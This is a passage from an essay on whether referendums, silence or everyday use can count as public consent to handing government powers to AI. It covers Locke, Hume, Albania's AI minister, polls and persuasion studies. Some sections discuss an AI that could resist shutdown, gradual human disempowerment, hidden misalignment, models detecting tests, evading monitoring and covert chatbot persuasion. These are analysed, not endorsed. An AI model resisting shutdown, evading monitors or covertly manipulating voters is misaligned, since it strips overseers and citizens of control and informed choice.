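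If the ministers had already dismissed the budget office and moved flood control to the new system before the vote, voters would have been approving something that had already happened, as in Austria. Voters can refuse only if the human budget office and emergency staff will still be in place the day after the vote, with enough money to do their work.

To respect a No, the ministers couldn't buy the same system under another name a week later unless something important had changed, and to respect a Yes, they would have to keep to the powers on the ballot. The Enabling Act had written limits and, unlike the example ballot, an expiry date, but neither was any use once nobody was left to enforce them.

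For the last test, foreign observers could watch the count quite easily. West Papua shows that they must also see how the vote was prepared and be willing to declare the vote a failure. An observer from a country that sells the AI system, or from an ally eager for it to be used, might be as keen to settle the matter as the UN was in 1969.

The analogy is unfair to the ministers in one way, because they haven't arrested anyone or invaded anywhere. Greece is the closest case, since the votes were counted honestly and most of the pressure came from abroad. But Greek voters were deciding about loans that other people controlled, whereas voters in the example own the powers they are asked to hand over. Their ministers can't claim that a No vote would leave the government without the means to govern.

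The historical comparison also makes a handover to AI look easier to reverse than it might be. Austria became independent again because foreign armies defeated the government that had annexed it, and a West German court could judge the Enabling Act because the regime it created was gone. Both reversals depended on people outside that regime's control. If a country hands its emergency response to an AI system that could resist being switched off, a later finding that the vote was unfair might change nothing. Before anyone voted, the country would need a shutdown method that works without the system's cooperation.

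## Whether silence and everyday use count as consent

A country can also hand decisions to AI without any vote. Suppose the example country never holds its referendum. The budget office first lets an AI system check its arithmetic, and a few years later the system writes the forecasts. Then it proposes the spending totals, and ministers sign them because they are usually sensible. After ten years, the AI in practice sets the budget, which makes this a decision handoff. When somebody complains, ministers reply that people have happily used the tax office's chatbot for years and hardly anyone objected, so the public must have agreed.

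The ministers are claiming tacit consent, which people give by silence or conduct and not by words or a vote.

### Locke's roads and Hume's ship

Locke needed the idea of tacit consent because few people had ever sworn allegiance to their government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who owns or uses any part of a country's territory thereby agrees to obey its laws. Renting a room for a week is enough, and so is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

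Locke thought tacit consent was less binding than express consent. In his view, someone who expressly joins a society becomes a member for good, but someone who consents tacitly is bound only while he uses the territory, and a landowner who sells his land may leave and join another country. So even if asking a chatbot for a recipe were tacit consent, like walking on the highway, people would be bound under Locke's argument only for as long as they kept using the chatbot.

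David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on low daily wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man freely accepts a ship captain's authority by remaining aboard, even though he was carried on asleep and could leave only by leaping to his death in the ocean. Hume added that implied consent is possible only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". He thought most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so they never consider whether they have a choice.

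Hume's ship is a better comparison for some uses of AI than for others. People can close a chatbot without serious harm. But if a benefits office replaces its staff with an AI system, a claimant has to deal with the system or go without the money, which makes her much more like the ship's passenger.

### Simmons's boardroom

Silence is sometimes real consent. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), Simmons describes a company chairman who tells his board he is moving the next meeting to another day and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the new day, just as if they had said yes.

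Simmons sets out conditions for silence to work like this, which come down to four:

1. The members know that the chairman is asking for their consent.
2. They have a set time in which to object, and they know when it ends.
3. Objecting is reasonably easy.
4. Objecting would not cost them very much.

A member's silence at a meeting is not consent if the member was asleep, if the chairman makes objecting unreasonably difficult, or if the chairman dismisses anyone who objects. Simmons thinks that merely living in a country is not consent either, because nobody ever asks most residents whether they consent.

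He also distinguishes consenting to something from being in favour of it. An English case, *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), shows the difference. A man wrote to his nephew offering £30 15s for a horse, and said he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew wanted to sell and told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale, but he never answered the letter. When the auctioneer sold the horse by mistake, the uncle sued him and lost, because the nephew's silence hadn't made a contract. Similarly, ministers who found out that most people privately liked the AI budget still wouldn't have the public's consent to it.

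### What people agree to when they use AI

More than a billion people use AI. A woman who asks a chatbot to improve a job application is making a choice about the application. She may also have accepted the company's terms, but that is an agreement about its service. Nobody has told her that using the chatbot will count as consent to AI in the budget office. Mary Schloendorff's agreement to ether didn't cover an operation, and inferring consent to AI in government from chatbot use is a much bigger stretch.

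Offices and companies adopt AI at different times, and nobody announces a deadline for objecting. People who complain early are told they are worrying about something that hasn't happened. A few years later, the office has already signed the contracts and the old staff have left.

Giving up a chatbot is an easy but poor way to object to government by AI. The company can't tell whether a customer who cancels her subscription objects to it or just found a cheaper product. People who have never used AI can't object this way at all, even if their tax bills depend on it.

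Refusing AI is much easier for some people than for others. A hobbyist who refuses loses very little, while an employee whose manager requires AI might lose her job. Refusing also tends to get harder over time, as offices close their human alternatives and people lose the skills to do without the systems.

Everyday use therefore fails the requirements that people know someone is asking for their consent and that they have a set time to object. It sometimes meets the other two. Making AI easier to avoid would be good for other reasons, but use still wouldn't count as consent as long as nobody was asking people for it.

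A defender of the ministers might say that people normally show approval by buying a product. In *Crossed Wires*, his Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley describes this usual arrangement, in which companies build things, citizens decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally ban poisons or child labour. Sidley thinks the arrangement breaks down for AI because nobody can trace a change in a person's opinions back to the system that influenced them. He complains that nobody held a referendum before companies released AI to billions of people, though he admits he doesn't know what the question would be.

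Another problem with markets is that people may buy something mainly because everybody else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, users wanted payment to leave while other students stayed, but would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. AI might work the same way for job applicants. Each one needs an AI-polished application if the others have one, but all of them might prefer that nobody had one.

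### Benefiting from a scheme

The ministers could drop the claim about consent and say that people who have enjoyed the benefits of AI owe it their cooperation. Nozick attacked this kind of argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, some neighbours find a public address system and use it to broadcast entertainment. They post a list assigning each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults one day to run it. One man has sometimes opened his window to enjoy the music or laughed at a story, and after 138 days his turn comes. Nozick thinks the man has no duty to take it, because he never agreed to the scheme and might value his free day more than a year of broadcasts.

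Simmons thinks Nozick's example shows less than it seems to, because the man mostly just receives the benefit of music that drifts down the street whether he wants it or not. People who accept a benefit, either by seeking it out or by taking it willingly and understanding the burden it places on others, may owe something in return. A student who pays for an AI tutor has accepted a benefit, while a family whose flood warning happens to come from an AI system has probably only received one.

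Even people who accept a benefit don't owe much in return. If the man had listened eagerly every day, he might owe his neighbours a day at the microphone, but he wouldn't owe them obedience. Likewise, the student owes the company her subscription fee, but she hasn't given its software any authority over her taxes.

### Many small choices

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

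1. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role, including making decisions.
2. Companies and governments that use it get ahead, so managers and officials have good reasons to adopt it, and competitors replace those who refuse.
3. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As they need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
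4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence laws and public opinion, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

They think the result could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Suppose that each year, officials in the example country let AI take over a tenth of the decisions that people still make. After 20 years, people would make about 12% of all decisions. No single year would look like a change of government, and the yearly change would shrink from 10% of all decisions in the first year to about 1.4% in the twentieth.

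A voter might have accepted each of these steps and still reject the result, because the effect of each step depends on the others. An AI forecast is fairly harmless while a human office can check it, and closing that office is fairly harmless while the AI only checks sums, so someone could reasonably approve of either change by itself without agreeing to both. Officials took these steps, so most residents didn't approve any of them.

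The third step of the argument is the most doubtful. People might keep their votes and property even if the economy stopped needing their work, much as retired people live on savings and pensions today. Aristocrats lost power as industry grew, but many stayed comfortable. These examples give some reason to hope that the outcome might be bearable, but they don't show that the public agreed to it, which is what the ministers need.

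Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, is less worried about power shifting without anyone deciding to transfer it. He points out that future generations eventually take over most of a society's decisions, though nobody deliberately chooses to hand them power. He thinks a good handoff to AI could look similar. It would resemble gradual disempowerment in some respects, but power would go to morally scrupulous AI systems rather than short-sighted profit-maximisers.

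Adelstein is right that power can change hands acceptably without a vote, as it does when a new generation comes of age. But his comparison with AI leaves out several things that make generational change acceptable. Old people die, so somebody has to replace them, whereas a budget office can keep its human staff. Young people come to power under existing rules, such as a voting age, and their parents keep their own votes. Young people also have to live under the decisions they make. If Adelstein's AI systems had political rights, some of this would apply to them too, but a legislature would first have to grant those rights, and the public could argue about that decision.

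### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025 the Albanian government launched Diella, an AI assistant that helped people find documents on its online services site, e-Albania. On 11 September the prime minister, Edi Rama, named it minister of state for artificial intelligence. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, he planned to gradually transfer to it decisions about which companies get government contracts, and said this would eliminate opportunities for bribery. The European Union has repeatedly criticised Albania for corruption in awarding these contracts.

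Rama's party had won a general election earlier that year, but he began to talk publicly about a digital minister only in the summer. Parliament did vote on the new Cabinet's programme. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) describes how Diella's avatar gave a three-minute speech from two large screens while opposition members banged on their tables. The speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

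By then Diella had helped with about a million enquiries and documents on e-Albania. Even use on this scale did not amount to consent to its authority, because people had gone to the site for things like certificates, and there was no AI minister at the time.

Anila Bisha, the actor who gave Diella its face and voice, has made a similar complaint. She says she signed only for the use of her image as a digital assistant. "No one asked me about that," she said of the ministerial role, as quoted in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… prima facie*. She went to court in February 2026, seeking €1 million, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government denies misusing her likeness and called the lawsuit "nonsense", according to Reuters' *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* (2026). An administrative court refused to suspend the use of her image before the main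 case.

Her claim is stronger than the public's in one respect, because she can show a judge a contract that describes what she agreed to, and users of e-Albania have no comparable document.

It is unclear how much power Diella, Albania's AI minister, has ever had. The law firm Akin reports in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* that people view the appointment as symbolic, because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. DW notes that Prime Minister Rama holds direct responsibility for Diella. Albania may have handed over little more than a title, if Rama still makes the decisions, or a significant power, if the software has begun to judge bids. Ordinary Albanians can't easily find out which is true, and people can't tacitly agree to a transfer when they don't know whether it has happened.

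The anti-corruption project also faces corruption allegations. The head of the department responsible for Diella has been under house arrest since December 2025 over alleged manipulation of government tenders, according to Citizen Digital's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'*. In September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). These allegations concern people, not the software, but they matter because the people who build and run such a system may gain the power that the public thinks a machine has.

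Rama hasn't backed down. That month he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, and 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* referred to it as "Minister Diella" in its coverage.

### What Americans say when somebody asks

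Albania's opposition objected loudly. In most places AI spreads with much less objection, and the ministers' case would be stronger if the people who stay quiet are content.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

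*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments. If use counted as consent, she would count as a supporter, even though she is frustrated that the president opposes regulating AI and rejects the argument that America must do something because China is doing it.

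Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he told a reporter. By Hume's test, people consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, so Theusch can't be consenting tacitly. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, has some concerns about overuse of AI but isn't bothered by the pace of change. If neither had spoken to a reporter, their silence would have looked the same.

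People under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60, even though AP-NORC has elsewhere found that young adults lead in adopting AI. This suggests that heavy use and serious doubts often go together, but doesn't prove it, since the young people who worry might not be the ones who use AI most.

The poll rules out reading silence as approval, at least in the United States. It also shows that dissenters have trouble finding anyone to vote for, since 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. But it doesn't show that Americans would vote No in the example referendum. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want it to forecast floods. The answers about human control are more relevant, but some of the people who gave them might be satisfied with ministers who sign the documents.

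### Turning adoption into consent

Some institutions already treat silence as agreement and do it reasonably well. British employers automatically enrol most workers in a pension. Each worker gets a letter explaining the choice and has a month to opt out and recover any contributions. Opting out has a moderate cost, because she gives up her employer's contributions.

A benefits office could introduce an AI system in a similar way. It would write to each claimant, explain which decisions the system would make, and give them two months to ask for a human caseworker. Asking for a caseworker would have to be a realistic option. If it meant waiting nine months for a payment that the AI would approve in a day, most claimants would have no more choice than Hume's passenger.

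Opting out doesn't work for a national budget, because one resident can't have a different budget from her neighbours. Switzerland has a procedure that suits collective decisions better. After the government publishes a new federal law, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, about 1% of the electorate. If they succeed, the country votes on the law; otherwise it can take effect. Swiss voters know about the procedure, so their silence is some evidence of consent. But collecting that many signatures takes organisation and money, so a trade union can use the procedure much more easily than a few worried residents can.

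The example country could copy this. Before the AI system began proposing spending totals, the ministers would have to publish what it would do, who supplied it and how the budget office could stop using it. Residents would then have 100 days to demand a vote. If nobody organised a petition, the ministers would have a much better claim to public consent than years of chatbot use give them, though Simmons's doubts about majority rule would still apply.

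Governments couldn't send a notice for every software update. People who get one every week stop reading them, as they do with cookie banners, and their silence would again be worthless as evidence of consent. The notices should come when the system gains real power, for instance when officials stop checking its work or when an office is about to dismiss the people who could do the system's job. In Albania, a good moment would have been before Diella went from finding documents to overseeing contracts.

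Timing matters most when change is gradual. If the ministers write to every household only after the AI has set ten budgets and the last human forecaster has retired, residents will have no alternative to choose, however clear the letter is.

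## What voters would need to know, and who would tell them

Suppose the letter to households goes out while the human budget office is still open. The ministers then have to decide what to put in it. Doctors face a similar problem, because a patient's agreement to an operation means little if she doesn't know what the operation is.

### What a patient has to understand

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. One is a signature that satisfies the hospital's rules. The other, which they call autonomous authorisation, requires a patient to authorise the treatment intentionally, with substantial understanding and without anyone else controlling her decision. A patient can satisfy the rules by signing a form she hasn't understood, and a voter can likewise cast a valid ballot for a proposal she hasn't understood.

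Substantial understanding is much less than full understanding. A patient has to grasp that she is giving permission, what the surgeon will do, and which consequences could matter to her, but she doesn't need to know how to tie off an artery.

Courts have concentrated on what doctors must disclose. Many used to judge this by what other doctors usually told their patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a young man became paralysed after a back operation, and his surgeon hadn't mentioned that the risk of paralysis was about 1%. A federal appeals court in Washington replaced medical custom with the reasonable-person standard, which requires doctors to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Because Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, there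 was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't usually mention this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which suggests that they would have considered the risk significant.

The reasonable-person standard suits a referendum, since ministers can't tailor the facts to each voter. They also can't make voters read the information they are sent. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich have argued that a patient's consent can be valid even if she ignores most of what her doctor properly disclosed, provided she knows what she is being asked to permit. Something like this must be true of public votes, because otherwise one household that threw away the government's letter could invalidate everyone's consent.

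A patient can be fairly safe without understanding surgery, because other people understand it. Licensing boards examine surgeons, and another surgeon can give a second opinion.

### What the letter would have to cover

A reasonable voter in the example referendum would want to know at least five things:

- **Scope:** whether the system could invent new taxes, for instance, or order the army to clear a town
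- **Aims:** what its developers trained it to achieve, how it weighs pensions against schools, and how sure anyone is that it really pursues those aims
- **Failure:** what mistakes it has made, whether someone could hack it, and what would happen if it broke down during a flood
- **Control:** who can change its instructions, including the company that supplies it
- **Ending:** who can switch it off, how long that would take, and whether human staff could take over

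The ballot gives a rough idea of the scope and nothing about the rest.

Voters rarely study a proposal in this much detail, but they can sometimes vote as if they had. In 1988 Californians voted on five rival measures to reform insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed people. This shortcut worked because voters had a fair idea of what insurers wanted. They could judge a proposal in the same way by whether the company selling the AI system supports it, but not by whether the system itself does, because the system's aims are among the things they need to find out.

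### Rost's argument about comparable minds

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited job, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty, and sincerely tries to do it. People can override the system and must renew its mandate regularly, so the arrangement is more cautious than the one in the example referendum. Rost applies six tests to this arrangement.

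| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people control it well enough that it couldn't interfere with them as it liked? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it hold only the powers that lower levels of government can't use well? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
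| Resilience | Could the rest of government cope if it broke down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Fails at present, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |

The legitimacy test draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires governments to justify their use of power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they can't follow. Rost distinguishes opaque systems from incomprehensible ones. COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is opaque because its maker kept the workings secret, and disclosure would fix that. A superintelligent system's reasoning might be incomprehensible, so that people couldn't follow it even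 if every step were disclosed.

Rost also argues that if nobody can judge an AI system's work, the usual checks on it would all weaken at once. By contrast, if a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor or appoint someone else next time.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. Whether a particular system has reached that point is a separate question, and the answer could differ from task to task. Rost expects the system's reasoning to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from thinking that people can't do. But people can check some answers they couldn't have found themselves, just as they can test a safe's combination by trying to open the door.

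Ordinary reliance on experts is a better test of the argument. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: how well they argue against each other, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track record. A cancer patient can use all five without knowing any biology. A voter could judge an AI system in much the same way if it were about as good as the best flood forecasters and treasury economists, because those experts could examine its work and argue about it in public.

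A system far beyond them would leave her with less evidence to judge it by. Its flood forecasts would still have a track record, but no human economist could vouch for its budgets, and she could only guess at its interests. Rost's worry is serious for a later system even if it doesn't apply to the first one. Since the example ballot has no end date, one Yes vote could cover both systems. Voters would need to learn from the letter whether ministers could install a much more capable version without asking them again.

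### What an honest letter could contain today

The parts of the letter about aims and failure would be the hardest to write. Anthropic's attempt to assess its own systems shows how much a developer can currently establish. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that nobody has noticed. The report also lists reasons why this might be wrong. For example, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognise more often than it thinks that they are being tested.

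METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

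The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. So a voter who carefully read everything Anthropic had published would have been too reassured. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

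In November METR published a closer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

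If the example country's system were built on a similar model, an honest letter might read, "Outside experts think this system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because it isn't capable enough. Nobody can yet confirm what it would do if it were capable enough. The experts saw evidence that we can't show you." Voters could validly consent on those terms, just as patients can consent to a drug trial knowing that some side effects haven't been discovered. But the reassurance would no longer hold once a more capable model replaced the old one.

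These reviews cover catastrophic risks at one company. They don't assess how well any AI system would set a budget. A government could test that directly, for example by comparing a system's proposals with the treasury's over several years.

Companies can have honest reasons for secrecy. Publishing a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone, including an AI model, evade it. Patients can consent to take a drug without seeing the trade secrets that regulators see. Voters need a reviewer who sees everything, whom the company can't silence, and who tells them when hidden evidence affected the conclusion. In November, METR had the right to say when hidden evidence affected its conclusion, which makes its redacted report much more useful than an ordinary company summary.

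### When AI systems brief the voters

Many voters would skip the letter and ask a chatbot. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that two in five Americans said in a recent survey that they had used AI to look up election information.

In most elections this is a question of accuracy. In a referendum on handing power to AI, it is also circular:

1. To give informed consent, voters need to know whether they can trust AI systems with power.
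2. They ask an AI system.
3. They have good reason to rely on its answer only if they can already trust it about this.

A surgeon who recommends an operation also has a conflict of interest, but the patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who won't be paid to operate. A second opinion from another company's chatbot is only a partial remedy, because the two systems may have learned from much of the same text and both companies may want governments to buy AI. Anthropic's risk report includes a review, written by Claude, of the assessment of whether Claude models are misaligned. That review may well catch errors, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts Claude.

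Voters who ask an AI about handing decisions to AI don't have to take its word when they can check the answer themselves. If a chatbot finds the clause in the supply contract about switching the system off, a voter can read the clause, but she has no similar way to check an assurance that the system means well.

Chatbots also get checkable facts wrong. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny summarised them in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for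 example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

Schaul and Duncan describe a larger test by the Washington Post, which asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. One of the more than 3,000 guides, written by ChatGPT, listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't happening. The errors often came from websites that also seemed to be written with AI, so voters who check a chatbot's answer on the web may just be relying on another chatbot.

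These tests bear only indirectly on informed consent. A wrong deadline can stop someone from voting, but it doesn't affect whether the people who did vote understood the proposal. Still, if chatbots make this many mistakes about dates that officials publish, voters have little reason to expect them to be more accurate about whether a budget system is safe.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot could also argue for one side. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish persuasion, which influences people by giving them reasons, from manipulation, which includes lying, withholding facts and misleading exaggeration. Persuasion is compatible with valid consent, however skilled the persuader is. A patient who agrees to surgery because her doctor gave her sound arguments for it has still made her own decision.

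AI systems are now very good persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI systems moved opinions further than every group of people they faced:

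- by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers
- by 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament
- by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions.

In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

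The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

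When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a referendum counts opinions on a single day, so a handoff with no end date could outlast the opinions that produced it by decades.

Few people would argue with a chatbot about policy for 14 minutes without being paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot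 but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The secret version had few chances to work, since 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, but more exposure didn't seem to help. Users also noticed a slight bias and became a little less willing to keep using the chatbot. Velez and colleagues warn that a determined company could do more than change a chatbot's instructions, for example by training the model to be more persuasive.

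If open conversations about an AI budget worked equally well, a campaign that reached nearly half of all voters just before polling day could turn an even split into a 60% Yes vote. That would be alarming, but if the arguments were honest and voters knew who was making them, the shift alone wouldn't invalidate anyone's consent.

The secret campaign swayed far fewer people, but it raises a much stronger objection to consent because the users thought they were getting neutral help. If the ministers or the supplier had arranged this, they would have tampered with the decision they wanted to rely on. As with threats, it makes more sense to examine what they did than to guess what each voter was thinking. A 1-point effect could easily have decided a vote of 50.4 to 49.6, though not one of 60 to 40. If the vote was that close, the ministers shouldn't rely on the Yes.

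If the supplier's chatbot tells voters that engineers can switch the system off within a day when it would really take a year, voters haven't consented to the year-long wait. The supplier can't blame them for believing the claim, given the finding that people are bad at spotting such errors. An accidental error by a chatbot unconnected to the supplier is more like bad advice from a friend, and ministers could probably still rely on the vote if they had published the right answer prominently.

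### Who should write the letter

The ministers want a Yes vote, so somebody else should write the information for voters. In 1995 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't spend public money campaigning for one side of a referendum, and since 1998 an independent body has explained referendum proposals to Irish voters. The example country could have a similar body answer the five questions, give it access to the supplier's confidential evidence, and bar the supplier from vetoing what it publishes.

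The ministers and the supplier could still campaign, and could use chatbots to do so if they labelled them and published the chatbots' instructions. Outside auditors could also ask popular chatbots the same questions every week and look for a sudden lean towards Yes, since even secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in the answers.

The independent body should test its draft on ordinary voters, who, unlike members of a citizens' assembly, will spend at most an evening reading it. If most of them finish it believing that the system can be switched off in a day when it would take a year, the body needs to rewrite the draft before anyone votes.

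## How the wording and the options of a referendum shape its result

Even voters who understand every line of the letter can only answer the question on the ballot. In the example referendum, the ministers wrote that question. They offered full control or none, combined the budget with emergencies, and gave no end date. The same voters might have produced a different result with a different ballot.

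### The agenda-setter model

The agenda setter is whoever decides which proposal voters may accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this gives the setter. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who writes a budget, puts it to a local vote and wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps from a sincere belief in education.

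Half the electorate wants more spending than the median voter does, and half wants less. Competition between candidates normally protects her, because if one promises to spend more than she wants, a rival can win by promising less. In a referendum, the setter who writes the proposal has no rival, and voters can only accept or reject it. They therefore compare it with the reversion point, which is what happens if it fails.

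Suppose the median voter in the example country wants AI systems to make 20% of the government's decisions, and loses one unit of utility for every percentage point above or below that. If a No result means no delegation at all, she loses 20 units, the same as she would lose if 40% were delegated. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote Yes when they are indifferent, so the ministers can get 40% approved, twice what she wants.

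Now suppose the ministers convince her that refusing would be as bad for her as a result 60 points from the 20% she wants, because the rival state would overtake the country. She will then accept anything up to 80%. In general, if she wants *m*% and believes that refusing would be as bad as a result *c* points away from that, the largest proposal she will accept is *m* + *c*, capped at 100%. Voters who want more delegation than she does and share her fear will also vote Yes, so her vote completes the majority.

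| What she thinks a No vote means | Cost to her of refusing | Largest proposal that passes |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes 20% of decisions | 0 | 20% |
| AI makes 10% of decisions | 10 | 30% |
| AI makes no decisions | 20 | 40% |
| The rival overtakes the country | 60 | 80% |

By frightening her, the ministers have doubled what they can obtain, although she still wants only 20%. At 80%, she is no better off than she expected to be if she refused, so the ministers have taken all the benefit of avoiding the danger.

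This works even if the fear is justified. If the rival really would do 60 units of damage and delegating 20% would prevent it, the voter is right to choose 80% over nothing. But the ministers never offered her the 20% proposal, which would have kept her safe without any loss to her.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on a new one, even though the sensible amount doesn't depend on the old bridge's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter might vote Yes even while preferring a cheaper replacement. A government that lets its human budget office decay before a referendum on AI gains the same advantage.

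The model also implies that an end date protects voters only if they have something acceptable to go back to. In the 1970s the US Congress considered making federal programmes justify their whole budgets every five years, to cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that this could increase spending on programmes that people didn't want to lose, because the agencies could threaten them with a budget of zero. Similarly, if an AI system's mandate expired after five years and the last human budget officials had already left, voters would have to choose between renewing it on whatever terms the ministers proposed and having no budget at all.

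Real setters know less than the setters in the model, and they may not want as much as they can get. Romer and Rosenthal show that the results barely change if the setter is whoever wants the most spending. They also found that the median voter isn't always the deciding voter, because which voter decides depends on how each one feels about the reversion point. The calculation above is therefore simpler than a real campaign would be.

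### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because the amount a school district could spend without voters' approval differed greatly between districts, for reasons that had little to do with what people wanted in the 1970s. A formula based on each district's spending in 1916 set that amount. In many districts it was too low to run the schools, and some schools closed for months after voters rejected a budget.

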